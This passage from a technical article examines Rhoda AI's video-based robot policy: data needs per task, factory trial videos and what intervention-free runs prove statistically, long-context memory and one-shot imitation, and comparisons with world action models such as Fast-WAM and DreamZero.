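The same split leaves the robot without a separate check on the video model's plans, because the inverse dynamics model can't detect a bad one. To override a bad plan, it would have to work out what the robot should do instead, which would require much of the task knowledge that Rhoda's design leaves to the video model. The next clip can correct a reach that has gone slightly wrong, but it comes too late if the robot has already dropped a cup.

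## How much robot data a new task needs, and how the robots did in factory trials

A model trained only on web video may not predict that a robot will do its job. Given frames of an arm above a box of bearings, it might predict that the arm stays still or that a person's hand reaches into the box. Post-training makes the model likely to predict that the robot unpacks the box. An operator steers the robot through the job many times, and developers continue training the model on the recordings.

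### The same training on different clips

The model's training target stays the same. If L(θ, D) is the average error that a model with internal numbers θ makes when it restores noised frames in a collection of clips D, the two stages are:

Pretraining: start from random θ and reduce L(θ, web video)

Post-training: start from the pretrained θ and reduce L(θ, robot recordings)

The second stage is much shorter, and developers often make each adjustment smaller to preserve what the model learned in pretraining. For LingBot-VA, the standard recipe in *Causal World Modeling for Robot Control* is 3,000 updates at a tenth of the peak learning rate used in pretraining. For tests on a real robot, the team used only 500 updates, at the full peak rate.

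The video model has to learn from the recordings what this robot looks like when it moves and which of many plausible futures the operator wants, but not that a dropped bearing falls or that cardboard bends. A VLA has to change more between pretraining and robot training, from predicting text to predicting actions. This difference could plausibly explain why a video model would need fewer recordings. It fits the results of simulated tests, in which mimic-video matched the performance of a similar VLA with a tenth of the demonstrations.

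Because the recordings include the operator's commands, they can also help train the inverse dynamics model. The video model learns to predict what the operator would do, including any hesitations. If the operator never drops a bearing, the recordings contain no example of picking one up off the floor, and the video model has to rely on what it learned from the web.

### Two trials with customers

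Rhoda's technical post describes two trials on customers' jobs. In the first, the robot decanted bearings, which means moving them from the packaging they arrived in to the factory's containers. Rhoda post-trained the model on 11 hours of recordings and published an uncut video of the robot working for an hour and a half.

Bearings are smooth, heavy for their size and roll easily. The packaging is probably harder to handle. A cardboard flap or a plastic bag lies in a slightly different position each time and moves when the gripper touches it, so an engineer can't program a fixed path for opening it. The robot also has to check whether a box is empty before moving on.

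In the second trial, the robot broke down containers. This usually means removing whatever is left inside, then taking the container apart or flattening it for reuse or recycling. The task is difficult because each step changes the container's shape. If one side folds badly, the robot has to adjust its next movement. Rhoda used 17 hours of recordings, and its video shows the robot running for 160 minutes without intervention.

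Small error rates also compound over long jobs. If a job has ten steps and the robot completes each one 99% of the time, it completes the whole job only 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90% of the time, unless it can recover from its mistakes. A robot that works for 160 minutes with nobody stepping in must either make very few mistakes or correct most of them itself.

Rhoda AI's launch announcement says the robot also exceeded the customer's KPIs, or performance targets, in the factory evaluation with cycles of under two minutes. The announcement doesn't give those targets, and meeting one for speed would be a very different achievement from meeting one for errors per thousand parts. It also doesn't name the customer or say whether this job was one of the two in the technical post.

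Jens Wiese, a former Volkswagen executive, says in the same announcement that the real challenge in manufacturing is delivering "consistent, reliable output" rather than solving a task once. His firm, Leitmotif, is one of Rhoda's investors, so his comment is not an outside endorsement, but consistent output is the right standard for judging the trials.

### The arms behind the results

Wooten told Koetsier that Rhoda had used the same partner's hardware for all its proofs of concept. The seven-jointed industrial arm already has the safety certification, load rating and communication bandwidth for factory work. A picture in The Robot Report's launch story shows two arms opening a box together.

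Rhoda started with humanoids and surveyed more than 120 hardware options. According to Wooten, many of the robots could carry only about three kilograms. Some makers advertised ten kilograms, but their robots could carry that much only briefly, not all day. An actuator that burned out every week would also be useless to a customer who expects three years of service.

The trials used industrial arms, which rarely break down in 160 minutes, so the runs mostly test the software, as Rhoda intended. They give little evidence of how FutureVision would perform on the wheeled humanoid that Rhoda is building. Its joints and cameras will be different, so it will need at least some new recordings. The arms also stand on fixed platforms, so they can only do jobs where everything is within reach.

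Neither Rhoda nor a named customer appears to have announced a robot in regular production since Wooten spoke of shipping this combination in 2026.

### What a run without failures can establish

If each cycle takes two minutes, a 90-minute video shows about 45 cycles. Suppose that nobody had to intervene in any of them. The true intervention rate could still be well above zero, because a robot that needs help occasionally will sometimes have a good hour and a half. If p is the chance that a cycle needs help and the cycles are independent, the chance of n clean cycles in a row is:

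(1 − p)ⁿ

The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 45 cycles, the limit p is 6.4%. The table also gives the limit for longer runs and shows what each limit would mean for a factory that runs 240 cycles in an eight-hour shift. The two-minute cycle is an assumption for both of Rhoda's videos.

| Length of run without intervention | Cycles | Highest intervention rate still plausible | Interventions per shift at that rate |
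|---|---|---|---|
| 90 minutes (bearings) | 45 | 6.4% | 15 |
| 160 minutes (containers) | 80 | 3.7% | 9 |
| 10 hours | 300 | 1.0% | 2 |
| 24 hours | 720 | 0.4% | 1 |
| 100 hours | 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 in four shifts |

Fifteen interventions in a shift would mean one about every half an hour, so somebody would have to stay nearby. Rhoda's robots may need far less help than that, but showing that they need it no more than once a shift would take a run of around 24 hours without any interventions.

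The videos rule out a very unreliable robot. If one cycle in ten needed help, the chance of 45 clean cycles in a row would be less than 1%, and the chance of 80 would be about 1 in 4,600. Many laboratory demonstrations of learned policies fail more often than that, so either run would be a good result if it was typical.

Rhoda has not said how it chose the runs. A company can't edit a failure out of an uncut video, but it could still film ten runs and publish the best one. If a robot needed intervention in 5% of cycles, a single 45-cycle run would have about a 10% chance of needing none. The chance of getting at least one such run in ten attempts would be 65%.

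Cycles in a factory aren't really independent, either. If a supplier changes its tape or afternoon sun falls across the table, the robot may fail repeatedly. One continuous run covers one set of conditions, so ten hours spread over several weeks and several deliveries of boxes would be a better test than ten hours in a single day.

Counting interventions also misses some failures. A robot can leave a bearing in the box, scratch it or put it in the wrong container and carry on without help, and the mistake may turn up later on the production line. To judge the trials, a customer would need the total numbers of attempted cycles, interventions and faulty results, and the time lost to retries. Rhoda has published none of these figures, nor a comparison with another policy or a human worker on the same job.

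### What the 10,000 hours count

Rhoda has given several figures for how much robot data a new task needs. Wooten told Koetsier that a fairly complex task, such as unpacking something and recycling all the materials, takes eight to ten hours of data. The launch announcement gives "as little as ten hours", and RoboPapers gives 20. The two trials used 11 and 17 hours, which is above Wooten's range but reasonably consistent with the other figures.

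The claim is much weaker as a comparison with VLAs. Wooten said that some VLAs had needed about 10,000 hours to learn "a pretty simple task", and Koetsier asks in the title of his interview whether Rhoda needs a thousand times less data. TBPN Digest's summary of Singh's interview goes further, saying that the data needed per task fell from tens of thousands of hours to roughly ten.

Figures of this size usually describe all the robot data behind a model, which developers collect once and which covers many tasks and often many robots. The figure to compare with Rhoda's 11 and 17 hours is the much smaller amount of data they add for each new task. LingBot-VA's developers, for example, pretrained it on about 16,000 hours of robot data, then taught it each real-world task with 50 demonstrations. If each demonstration lasted five minutes, that would be just over four hours of data per task.

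After the team fine-tuned the VLA π0.5 on the same 50 demonstrations, it completed 73% of the steps in a ten-step breakfast task. That is too unreliable for a factory, but it is evidence against the idea that a VLA needs 10,000 hours of data for one simple task.

A fair count of Rhoda's robot data would also include more than the task recordings. The inverse dynamics model needs about ten hours of data for each type of robot, so the first task on a new arm might take 21 or 27 hours in total. The launch announcement also mentions robot data for learning "embodiment-specific behaviors" but doesn't say how much. Even allowing for this, Rhoda's total is probably far below that of most VLAs. Its advantage is that it needs less general robot data. It is much less clear whether it needs fewer hours for each new task.

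An average over many tasks makes the difference easier to see. If a developer collects G hours of general robot data and T hours for each task, then for N tasks the average is:

Hours per task = G ÷ N + T

If G is 10,000 hours and T is 10 hours, the first task needs 10,010 hours of data. Over 1,000 tasks, the average falls to 20 hours per task. A company that expects to automate thousands of jobs can spread out the initial 10,000 hours, but one with only a handful of customers has good reason to avoid collecting them.

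The task recordings are inexpensive. Wooten's lower figure for staffing a workstation over three shifts is $200,000 a year, or about $23 an hour if the station runs day and night all year. At that rate, 17 hours of an operator's time costs around $400, not counting the robot or the engineers. Ten thousand hours would cost $230,000.

The hours of data used to train a task also mean little without a success rate. *Praxis-1*, a world action model from Runway, a company best known for its video generators, starts from video pretraining, as FutureVision does. According to *Runway bets on video pretraining and open weights for robotics* (O’Shei, 2026), Runway reports that the policy learned to handle planks in a warehouse from 30 minutes of examples and cleared a disordered pile in six of ten attempts. Thirty minutes was therefore enough for the robot to do the task some of the time, but not reliably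 enough to run unsupervised. With ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 30% to over 80%.

### LingBot-VA and π0.5 on the same demonstrations

*Causal World Modeling for Robot Control* provides the closest independent test of Rhoda's claim about data. It compares π0.5 with LingBot-VA, whose design resembles the DVA's. LingBot-VA's developers have an interest in how their own model performs, but not in Rhoda's success.

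They varied the number of demonstrations for simulated tasks on RoboTwin and for the breakfast task, in which a two-armed robot toasts bread, pours water and serves the food. The table gives progress scores, the percentage of steps the robot completed. On the real robot, a step that needed a second try earned half marks.

| Demonstrations | Breakfast: LingBot-VA | Breakfast: π0.5 | Simulation: LingBot-VA | Simulation: π0.5 |
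|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | not tested | not tested | 46.6 | 36.3 |
| 10 | 61.1 | 45.5 | 58.2 | 50.7 |
| 25 | 81.7 | 60.0 | 74.2 | 70.5 |
| 50 | 97.0 | 73.0 | 84.6 | 81.2 |

On the real robot, LingBot-VA did about as well with 10 demonstrations as π0.5 did with 25, and better with 25 than π0.5 did with 50, so it needed roughly half the data or a little less. The reduction was smaller in simulation, where π0.5 would have needed about a third more demonstrations to match the score LingBot-VA got with 25. These reductions are useful but far smaller than a thousandfold.

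In simulation, LingBot-VA's lead shrinks from ten points to three as the number of demonstrations increases, as you would expect if video pretraining mainly makes up for missing data. On the breakfast task, however, the lead grows from 16 points to 24. This suggests that video pretraining may provide a benefit there that more demonstrations don't replace, at least up to 50, although one task is weak evidence.

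After training on 50 demonstrations, each policy attempted the breakfast task 20 times. The team used the same starting positions for both policies and alternated between them, so a gradual change in lighting, for example, would have affected both equally. The policies averaged 9.7 and 7.3 of the ten steps, a difference too large to be chance.

The success rates look much closer, at 75% for LingBot-VA and 70% for π0.5, but the scoring is inconsistent. Under the stated rule, a trial succeeds only if the robot completes every step. In the trial-by-trial results, π0.5 missed at least one step in all 20 trials, yet 14 of them count as successes. In one of those 14, π0.5 failed only at pouring, but a LingBot-VA trial with the same single failure counts as unsuccessful.

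Under the stated rule, LingBot-VA would have 15 successes and π0.5 none. The marks for π0.5 fit a looser rule that requires the robot to complete only the last two steps. Under that rule, LingBot-VA would have 19 successes and π0.5 would have 14. The published rates understate LingBot-VA's lead on this task under either rule. Across all six real-world tasks, which also included inserting tubes and folding clothes, the published success rates averaged 59.2% for LingBot-VA and 39.2% for π0.5.

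The breakfast results also show that a robot can score highly on individual steps and still be unreliable. LingBot-VA completed 97% of the steps but only 75% of the breakfasts, close to the 74% expected if each of ten steps succeeded independently (0.97¹⁰). If Rhoda's robots ran for 45 or 80 cycles without help, they were much more reliable than this. Rhoda's robots may also have had several times as many examples, since 11 hours of recordings would contain 330 two-minute demonstrations and 17 hours would contain 510. The jobs are too different for a closer comparison.

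### The case for collecting more robot data

LingBot-VA is also imperfect evidence for Rhoda because it relies on 16,000 hours of general robot data. The data covers several types of robot and includes some simulated recordings and some from people using handheld grippers. When the team skipped training on this data and fine-tuned the original video generator directly on the RoboTwin tasks, average success on the easy version fell from 92.0% to 80.6%, and on tasks with three steps it fell from 90.4% to 67.6%.

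Some of that loss may have occurred because the same stage also converted Wan2.2-5B from a bidirectional model into a causal one and taught it to output actions. The version that skipped this stage had to learn all of this from the task data. Rhoda's design avoids both problems. Still, the result suggests that a video model can gain a good deal from general robot data, and Rhoda has not published a test of whether its own model would.

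Other developers are betting on much more data, following the example of language models. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) says that vast amounts of training data drove much of AI's recent progress, and that the datasets for language models have doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. Robot data is harder to increase at that pace. Collecting the 700,000 hours that Wooten mentioned would take 350 people a year, at 2,000 hours each.

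Generalist AI, a startup founded in 2024, and Physical Intelligence are among the companies that have taken this route. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia-Backed Robotics Firm Generalist AI Valued at $2 Billion* (2026) reports that Generalist raised $400 million in June, slightly less than Rhoda's launch round. The funding is a sign of investors' confidence, but it isn't evidence of how well the robots work.

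Researchers at Physical Intelligence found that pretraining a policy on diverse robot data helps it learn from recordings of people. With enough of this pretraining, their method nearly doubled performance in situations that appeared only in the human recordings. If this holds more widely, a company that avoids robot data may get less out of human video.

Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoid robots, tested how much a large dataset of human behaviour helped its Helix 2.5 model in 30 homes that were new to the robots. The robots had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds, and a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole job. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that the model succeeded in 56% of trials with the dataset and 9% without it.

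Figure's result supports collecting data on a large scale, but the data shows people, so the result doesn't favour teleoperated robot data over Rhoda's approach. The companies' aims also differ, because Figure wants a robot to work in a home it has never entered, whereas Rhoda records each job before the robot takes it on. A 56% success rate in an unfamiliar house is impressive as research, but a factory would prefer a robot that was trained on 17 hours of recordings of its job and hardly ever fails.

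Ten or 20 hours of robot data is not much for a job that a factory will repeat for years, but Wooten acknowledged that it is far too much for a warehouse where the robot packs a new kind of item every couple of hours. For jobs like that, Rhoda wants the robot to learn from a written instruction or by watching a person do the job.

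## Memory of past frames, and copying a single human demonstration

To copy a job from one demonstration, a robot has to keep the demonstration in memory while it works. Most robot policies have almost no memory. *RoboTTT* (Jiang, Chebotar et al., 2026), an NVIDIA-led paper on longer memory for VLAs, notes that most VLAs receive only the current camera images or a few recent sets, typically two to eight. FutureVision's video model receives hundreds of frames, and it needs them for some jobs even without a demonstration.

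### Why the current frame can be ambiguous

Suppose a robot has to put two spoonfuls of sugar in a coffee, an example from Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*. The sugar dissolves, so the coffee looks the same before the first spoonful, after one and after two. In an operator's recordings, that image comes up three times per cup. Twice the operator adds sugar, and once the operator stops. A policy that has only the current image can at best learn those proportions, so it adds sugar with a probability of 2/3 each time. Its chance of adding exactly two spoonfuls is:

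2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/27 ≈ 15%

More recordings wouldn't help a policy that sees only the current image, because that image doesn't show the earlier spoonfuls. A policy whose context includes them could act correctly every time.

Rhoda doesn't state its video model's frame rate, so the time its context covers is uncertain. The table gives that time for a few assumed rates.

| Frames of context | 5 per second | 10 per second | 20 per second | 30 per second |
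|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.6 s | 0.8 s | 0.4 s | 0.3 s |
| 200 | 40 s | 20 s | 10 s | 7 s |
| 500 | 100 s | 50 s | 25 s | 17 s |

If the robot has three cameras and their images count separately, each span is a third as long. Most of these spans are much shorter than a two-minute factory cycle, but the context only has to reach back to whatever determines the next step. If the spoonfuls are five seconds apart, then at any of these rates 200 frames from one camera are enough and eight are too few.

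### The shell game and returns processing

Rhoda's technical post demonstrates this memory with a shell game. A person hides an object under one of several identical shells and shuffles them, and the robot has to find it. The last frame doesn't show which shell hides the object, so the model has to follow every swap from the moment the object disappeared. Errors compound, so a model that follows each swap correctly 95% of the time would still be tracking the right shell after ten swaps only about 60% of the time.

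The other demonstration is closer to a customer's job. The robot processes a returned item by unpacking it, inspecting it, folding it, repackaging it and putting it in a bin. A garment can look much the same just before and just after inspection. When Rhoda limited the model to eight frames, the robot lost its place and repeated steps. This is consistent with the table, since a two-second pause would push everything useful out of an eight-frame context.

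Rhoda reports no success rates for either demonstration. With three shells, a robot that guesses finds the object one time in three, so a single success means little. Three in a row would happen by luck less than 4% of the time. The eight-frame comparison is more informative because it changes only how many past frames the model sees. The comparison would be fairest if Rhoda trained the short version separately, because a model that has learned to rely on a long history may do badly when most of it is removed.

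Results on a similar task suggest the shell game is hard. Dai, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested memory on 16 simulated tasks in *RoboMME*. In one, containers cover coloured cubes and swap places, and the robot has to uncover the cube of a given colour. π0.5, which has no memory, succeeded 19% of the time, and the best method with memory succeeded 38%. People scored 92%, though they only had to choose the next step while a planner moved the arm. When the simulator identified the correct container for the policy, success rose to 99%, so nearly all the failures came from losing track of the cube.

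Most of the policies in this test could keep only 512 tokens (the units into which a model divides its input) of history, about as many as the robot's cameras supply at a single moment. The low scores therefore show how hard the task is with a small memory, and a model with hundreds of full frames in memory might do much better.

### Stage labels, written notes and stored images

If a robot keeps losing its place in a five-step job, its developers could add a label for the current stage, such as "fold", to its input instead of giving it a memory of past images. The difficulty is knowing when to change the label. In the tests by Dai and colleagues, a version of π0.5 that received correct written subgoals from the simulator averaged 50% across the 16 tasks, and 84% when the subgoals included the target's position in the image. When a vision-language model wrote the subgoals instead, the averages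 were 29% and 33%.

Written notes can cover much more time than frames. *MEM* (2026) describes a VLA that keeps a summary of past events in ordinary language, along with video of the last few seconds. Its memory spans up to 15 minutes, which would be 18,000 frames at 20 frames a second. A note such as "the first spoonful is in" is enough for the coffee task. But a written summary is a poor record of how a hand moved or exactly where a sleeve was folded.

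Trials on a real robot show this trade-off. Dai and colleagues gave each policy ten attempts at four tasks, and the table gives the number of successes.

| Task | No memory | Written subgoals | Selected past images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put away a set number of fruits | 2 | 9 | 6 |
| Track a hidden cube | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Pick up the same block again | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Reproduce a pattern from a video | 0 | 2 | 8 |

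Memory stored as words works better for counting, and memory stored as images works better for copying a movement. The differences in the two middle rows are too small to mean much with ten attempts. Rhoda's context of past frames should help most with the kind of task in the last row, but the model would probably also need written notes or stage labels for a job that lasts several minutes.

### When more history makes a policy worse

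Longer memory has often harmed policies that learn by imitation. One reason is a shortcut that researchers call the copycat problem. In an operator's recordings, the arm usually continues what it was just doing, whether moving or resting. A policy that receives the history can therefore predict most actions by repeating the last one, without using the position of the cup. On the robot, it may then stay still indefinitely or reach past the cup.

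Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, measured this by training a small network to predict each action from the previous one alone:

Predictability ratio = network's error on the operator's actions ÷ network's error on the policy's actions

A ratio above 1 means the policy's actions follow from its earlier ones more closely than an operator's do. Older policies, which output one best estimate of the action, had ratios above 1. Newer diffusion policies, which generate actions by denoising, had ratios roughly 10 to 100 times too low, so they made too little use of their recent actions. Torne and colleagues therefore trained the policy to predict its past actions as well as its future ones, which tripled the average success rate of long-context policies.

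Sobol Mark and colleagues say the more basic cause of the harm is that training covers too few of the possible histories. If each of 20 past moments could have gone two ways, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible histories. Operators who rarely make mistakes record very few of these histories, so a robot that has missed the cup twice has a history unlike anything in its training.

Their experiments show that good results on recordings can be misleading. A simulated robot had to enter a seven-digit password, and the team trained its policy to count the buttons pressed. The count became more accurate on new recordings of experts, but during the robot's own attempts the count's accuracy fell from 86% to 18% and the success rate fell from 56% to 19%. The team's solution is to use a vision-language model to pick out a few key images, such as the moment when each spoonful of sugar lands in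 the cup, and keep only those. Missed attempts then no longer clutter the history. On real robots, this method's success rate was 70% higher than the best alternative's.

But someone has to define the key moments for each task. Shah, Li and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin warn that such hand-designed rules may not transfer to other settings. They see attention over a long context as a promising alternative because the model learns from data what to retrieve. Rhoda's video model also works this way.

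The case against simply adding frames is also weaker than it first appeared. In *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained nearly 200 policies, varying the amount of data, network design and context length. With a suitable design and the usual amount of data, long contexts worked well on many tasks. A design that earlier critics had used failed badly, which may partly explain their pessimism. In one task, the robot had to push a block to the centre of the table and later return it to where it started. Long-context policies that failed this task usually did so because they couldn't push the block properly, and those that could push it generally remembered where it had started.

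With half the usual data, longer contexts still reduced success on some tasks. Training one policy on a mixture of short and long contexts reversed much of that drop. As a similar precaution, LingBot-VA 2.0 varies the length of its history during training.

Jiang and colleagues found that history both hurt and helped performance on the same robot. They compared a VLA with no history, the same VLA with one past frame, and RoboTTT, which compresses a long history into a small network that keeps learning as the robot works. RoboTTT was pretrained on sequences of about 8,000 time steps, or more than four minutes. The table gives successes out of total trials.

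| Task | No history | One past frame | RoboTTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assemble a toy vehicle | 3/20 | 0/20 | 9/20 |
| Assemble a circuit | 3/20 | 8/20 | 13/20 |
| Ten-stage assembly lasting five minutes | 0/10 | 0/10 | 2/10 |
| Refit a part that a person has removed | 21/40 | 8/40 | 33/40 |

One extra frame helped with the circuit but made the robot much worse at noticing and refitting a missing part. The policies with little or no history also confused stages that looked alike and skipped steps. Rhoda's eight-frame version had a similar problem, but it repeated steps. When Jiang and colleagues shortened RoboTTT's pretraining sequences to about half a minute, its average task score fell from 71.5% to 43.9%. A different compressed memory didn't improve consistently with longer sequences, so length alone isn't enough.

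Rhoda's design may avoid some of these problems. Its video model learns from web video to use long histories, and web video covers far more sequences of events than 11 or 17 hours of robot recordings. But web video contains few examples of this robot failing at this job. Leapfrog Inference also gives the model the arm's current movement, which is what a copycat policy relies on too heavily. Success rates at several context lengths would show how much this matters, but Rhoda has not published any.

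### Copying a person from one video

The same context can hold a demonstration. A person does the task in front of a camera, the system places that video ahead of the robot's recent frames, and the video model predicts what comes next:

p(next clip | demonstration, recent frames)

The demonstration changes only the model's input and leaves its weights, the internal numbers that post-training would change, fixed. Researchers therefore call this in-context learning. Replacing the demonstration immediately gives the robot a different task.

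The video model has to turn a scene with a human hand into a clip of a robot arm doing the equivalent, which means handling any mismatch between the two bodies. The inverse dynamics model can stay the same because it translates only the generated clip, which shows the robot.

In its first test, on sorting, Rhoda trained the robot with about a dozen objects at one table, then moved it to an office with objects that were not in the training data. The robot had to sort them the way a person had just shown it. The new objects and surroundings make it unlikely that the robot was replaying memorised movements, but sorting was still the same kind of task it had been trained on.

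In the second test, the robot copied a drawing, and both the shape and the order of the strokes mattered. The order makes this a good test of memory, because the finished drawing doesn't reveal it. Four strokes, for example, can be drawn in 24 different orders that all produce the same picture. To choose the right one, the model has to use the whole demonstration. Rhoda gives no success rates for either test.

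The closest published measurement comes from RoboTTT. The robot had to build an electronic circuit after seeing a single video of a person assembling it by hand. It succeeded in six of ten trials, while a policy with a simpler compressed memory never did. The robot had trained on 20 other arrangements of the circuit, with five to 20 human videos of each. So it used the video to identify which version of a familiar job to do, as Rhoda's robot probably did in the sorting test. Unlike Rhoda's model, RoboTTT also changes some of its weights as it processes the video.

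Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, published in August 2026, covers a wider range of tasks. With one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds in its context, the model averaged 59% success on ten short tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet. The company had not designed its training around these tasks or copying demonstrations. Ten small weight updates, using five minutes of recordings per task, raised the average to 83%.

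Most of these demonstrations were easier to copy than an ordinary video of a person because they came from a robot or from somebody using handheld grippers, and included the movements as well as the images. Generalist AI reports that the model can copy bare human hands only "in some cases". The model also learned from a very large collection of physical interaction data, which Rhoda is trying to do without.

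A demonstration also takes up context that the robot needs for its own recent past. GEN-1.5 has a 30-second context, so a 12-second demonstration leaves 18 seconds. If Rhoda's model kept 300 frames at 20 frames a second, it would have a 15-second context, and the same demonstration would leave three seconds. Showing a full two-minute job would require a lower frame rate, a much longer context or a way to shorten the video.

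In mid-2026, Wooten told Koetsier that doing new tasks from text or visual instruction alone felt "one to two years away", but warned that such predictions are hard. He described copying people as an active research area, though Rhoda had already shown a couple of demonstrations of it.

The sorting test is a real step towards Wooten's warehouse example, because the job in that example stays the same while the objects change. Learning an unfamiliar job from one video is harder, and neither of Rhoda's tests clearly involves it. GEN-1.5 makes the estimate more plausible for short, simple tasks. For longer ones, reliability is the main obstacle. If each of the five steps in the returns job succeeded 59% of the time, the robot would finish about 7% of the returns.

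## Whether the robot needs to generate the future while it works

FutureVision's video model has to finish a clip before the inverse dynamics model can produce any movement. This takes computing time in every cycle, much of it spent on details the arm doesn't need. During 2026, several research groups tested whether a robot could keep the benefits of video prediction without generating video while it works. Some skipped predicting the future altogether, while others found a compromise in which the model starts the prediction but never turns it into a picture.

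### The designs and their costs

NVIDIA's overview groups world action models by how they use video on the robot. Rhoda's DVA generates video, then infers the actions from it, as UniPi did. DreamZero and Cosmos Policy generate video and actions together. *Fast-WAM* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict video, but the model generates only actions when it runs on the robot.

*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* describes DreamZero, a single network of 14 billion parameters adapted from the video generator Wan2.1. It receives noisy video and noisy actions and removes some of the noise from both at each step. DreamZero's developers expected one shared network to keep video and actions in closer agreement than two separate models would. When DreamZero failed, the cause was usually a mistake in the generated video, which the arm then followed closely.

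But sharing a network doesn't guarantee this agreement. *Cycle WAM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) further trains a smaller model of the same kind to turn video into actions and those actions back into video. A wrong action tends to lead to the wrong video, which gives the model an error to learn from.

*Cosmos Policy* (2026) writes the numbers for each action into extra video frames, so the video model needs no new parts. The model denoises these frames along with the ordinary ones, and averaging the values across an extra frame then recovers the action. With 50 demonstrations per task, this policy succeeded in 67.1% of trials on RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks.

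*What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for the computation these designs need. K is the number of denoising steps needed to generate either a clip or a run of actions. C_vid is the computation needed to run the video model once with future frames, C_cur to run it once on the current frame alone, and C_act to run one action step. The first row adapts the paper's formula to Rhoda's design, with C_idm for the computation the inverse dynamics model needs.

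| Design | Example | Cost of one prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Generate video, then infer actions | DVA | K × C_vid + C_idm |
| Generate video and actions together | DreamZero | K × C_vid + K × C_act |
| Skip the future on the robot | Fast-WAM | C_cur + K × C_act |
| Run the video model once on a future of pure noise | Simple-WAM | C_vid + K × C_act |

With K = 10, Zhou and colleagues measured 286.9 milliseconds for generating both together, 62.0 for skipping the future and 74.7 for the design in the last row. Solving the three formulas gives about 24 milliseconds for C_vid, 11 for C_cur and 5 for C_act. Ten runs of the video model take about 236 of the 287 milliseconds. They take this long because a clip contains far more data than a sequence of actions, and because the video model has 5 billion parameters, five times as many as the action module.

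Skipping the video saves this much only if a small, separate module produces the actions. DreamZero has no such module, and its developers found that generating only actions saved little time, because the actions still had to pass through the whole network at every step.

The team reduced the number of steps instead. The original version took 16 steps and about 5.7 seconds. When two successive steps pointed in nearly the same direction, the team reused the earlier result, which left four full steps. Together with faster software and hardware, this cut the time to about 350 milliseconds. A final version, DreamZero-Flash, takes one step and about 150 milliseconds. The team trained it to produce clean actions while the video was still mostly noise, so even the fastest system that generates video and actions together acts without first producing a clear picture.

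### Rhoda's claim to be first

Rhoda claims in its technical post that the DVA was the first system to denoise video fully during real-time closed-loop control. That claim is too broad, because *VILP* (Xu, Qiu and She, 2025) did this on a small scale a year earlier. The VILP system generated clips of a few frames, each about 96 by 160 pixels, and a small network translated each pair of neighbouring frames into actions. The arm executed only the first few actions before the system generated a new clip.

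On a real robot, a complete prediction with 16 denoising steps took 238 milliseconds. The arm succeeded in pushing two blocks into a set arrangement in 7 of 15 attempts. UniPi took 1.4 seconds per prediction and never succeeded. Xu and colleagues claimed that their robot policy was the first to generate video in real time.

VILP's video model learned only from recordings of the task, so it lacked the general knowledge that Rhoda wants from web video. DreamZero, whose paper came out a month before Rhoda's post, started from a web-trained generator, but it generates actions along with the video instead of inferring them from a finished clip. Rhoda may therefore have been the first to run a real-time loop that combines web-scale pretraining, complete clips and separate translation of video into actions. Outsiders can't check how complete the clips are because Rhoda hasn't published their resolution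 or the number of denoising steps.

### The case for skipping the future

Learning to predict video may teach a policy how objects move, and generating video while the robot works may help the policy choose what to do next. Most systems do both, which makes it hard to tell where the benefit of video prediction comes from.

To separate the effect of training on video prediction from that of generating the future on the robot, Yuan and colleagues built four versions of the same policy from the Wan2.2-5B generator and a one-billion-parameter action module. One version, Fast-WAM, is trained on video prediction, but its action module can never read the future frames, even in training. On the robot, the video model processes the current camera image once, and the action module works from the result. Two other versions generate the future, one before the actions and the other together with them.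 The fourth has the same structure as Fast-WAM but isn't trained on video prediction.

The table gives average success rates in per cent on RoboTwin's two-armed and LIBERO's one-armed simulated tasks.

| Version | RoboTwin | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|
| Skips the future (Fast-WAM) | 91.8 | 97.6 |
| Generates video, then actions | 91.3 | 98.0 |
| Generates both together | 90.6 | 98.5 |
| Skips the future, with no video training | 83.8 | 93.5 |

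Removing the video training lowered the RoboTwin score by eight points, but removing video generation did not lower it. Fast-WAM took 190 milliseconds per prediction, compared with 810 for the version that generated video first. In a towel-folding test on a real robot, the version without video training succeeded 10% of the time. The three versions with video training did much better, with fairly similar success rates. The one that generated video first had the highest success rate, but Fast-WAM finished faster.

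Generating video first changed which tasks the robot did well, even though the overall scores matched. On RoboTwin, Fast-WAM pressed a stapler successfully in about 94% of trials, while the version that generated video first managed about 54%. For putting a can in a basket, the rates were 70% and about 33%. Without these two of the 50 tasks, the version that generated video first would have led by about one point overall. It was clearly better at some tasks that require precise placement, such as moving a stapler onto a pad (87% compared with about 71%).

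These tests also resembled the training data. RoboTwin's harder version varies the scene at random, but 25,000 of the 27,500 training demonstrations had the same kind of variation. NVIDIA's overview considered the simulation evidence for skipping generation too limited to be convincing.

### What skipping costs in unfamiliar conditions

Zhou and colleagues ran a harder test of the argument. Using the same video generator and training settings as Fast-WAM, they compared a version of the policy whose action module could read the future frames while the model denoised them with a version whose action module couldn't. The table gives success rates in per cent.

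| Test | Generates the future | Skips the future |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks (LIBERO) | 97.75 | 96.85 |
| Changed conditions (LIBERO-Plus) | 67.72 | 53.75 |
| Ten demonstrations per task | 96.95 | 88.50 |
| New tasks, with no data | 6.25 | 2.10 |
| New tasks, with video but no action data | 69.90 | 5.90 |

On familiar tasks, the two versions scored less than a point apart, which agrees with what Yuan and colleagues found. In the other tests, the version that didn't generate the future scored lower, by 14 points when the camera, lighting or another condition changed.

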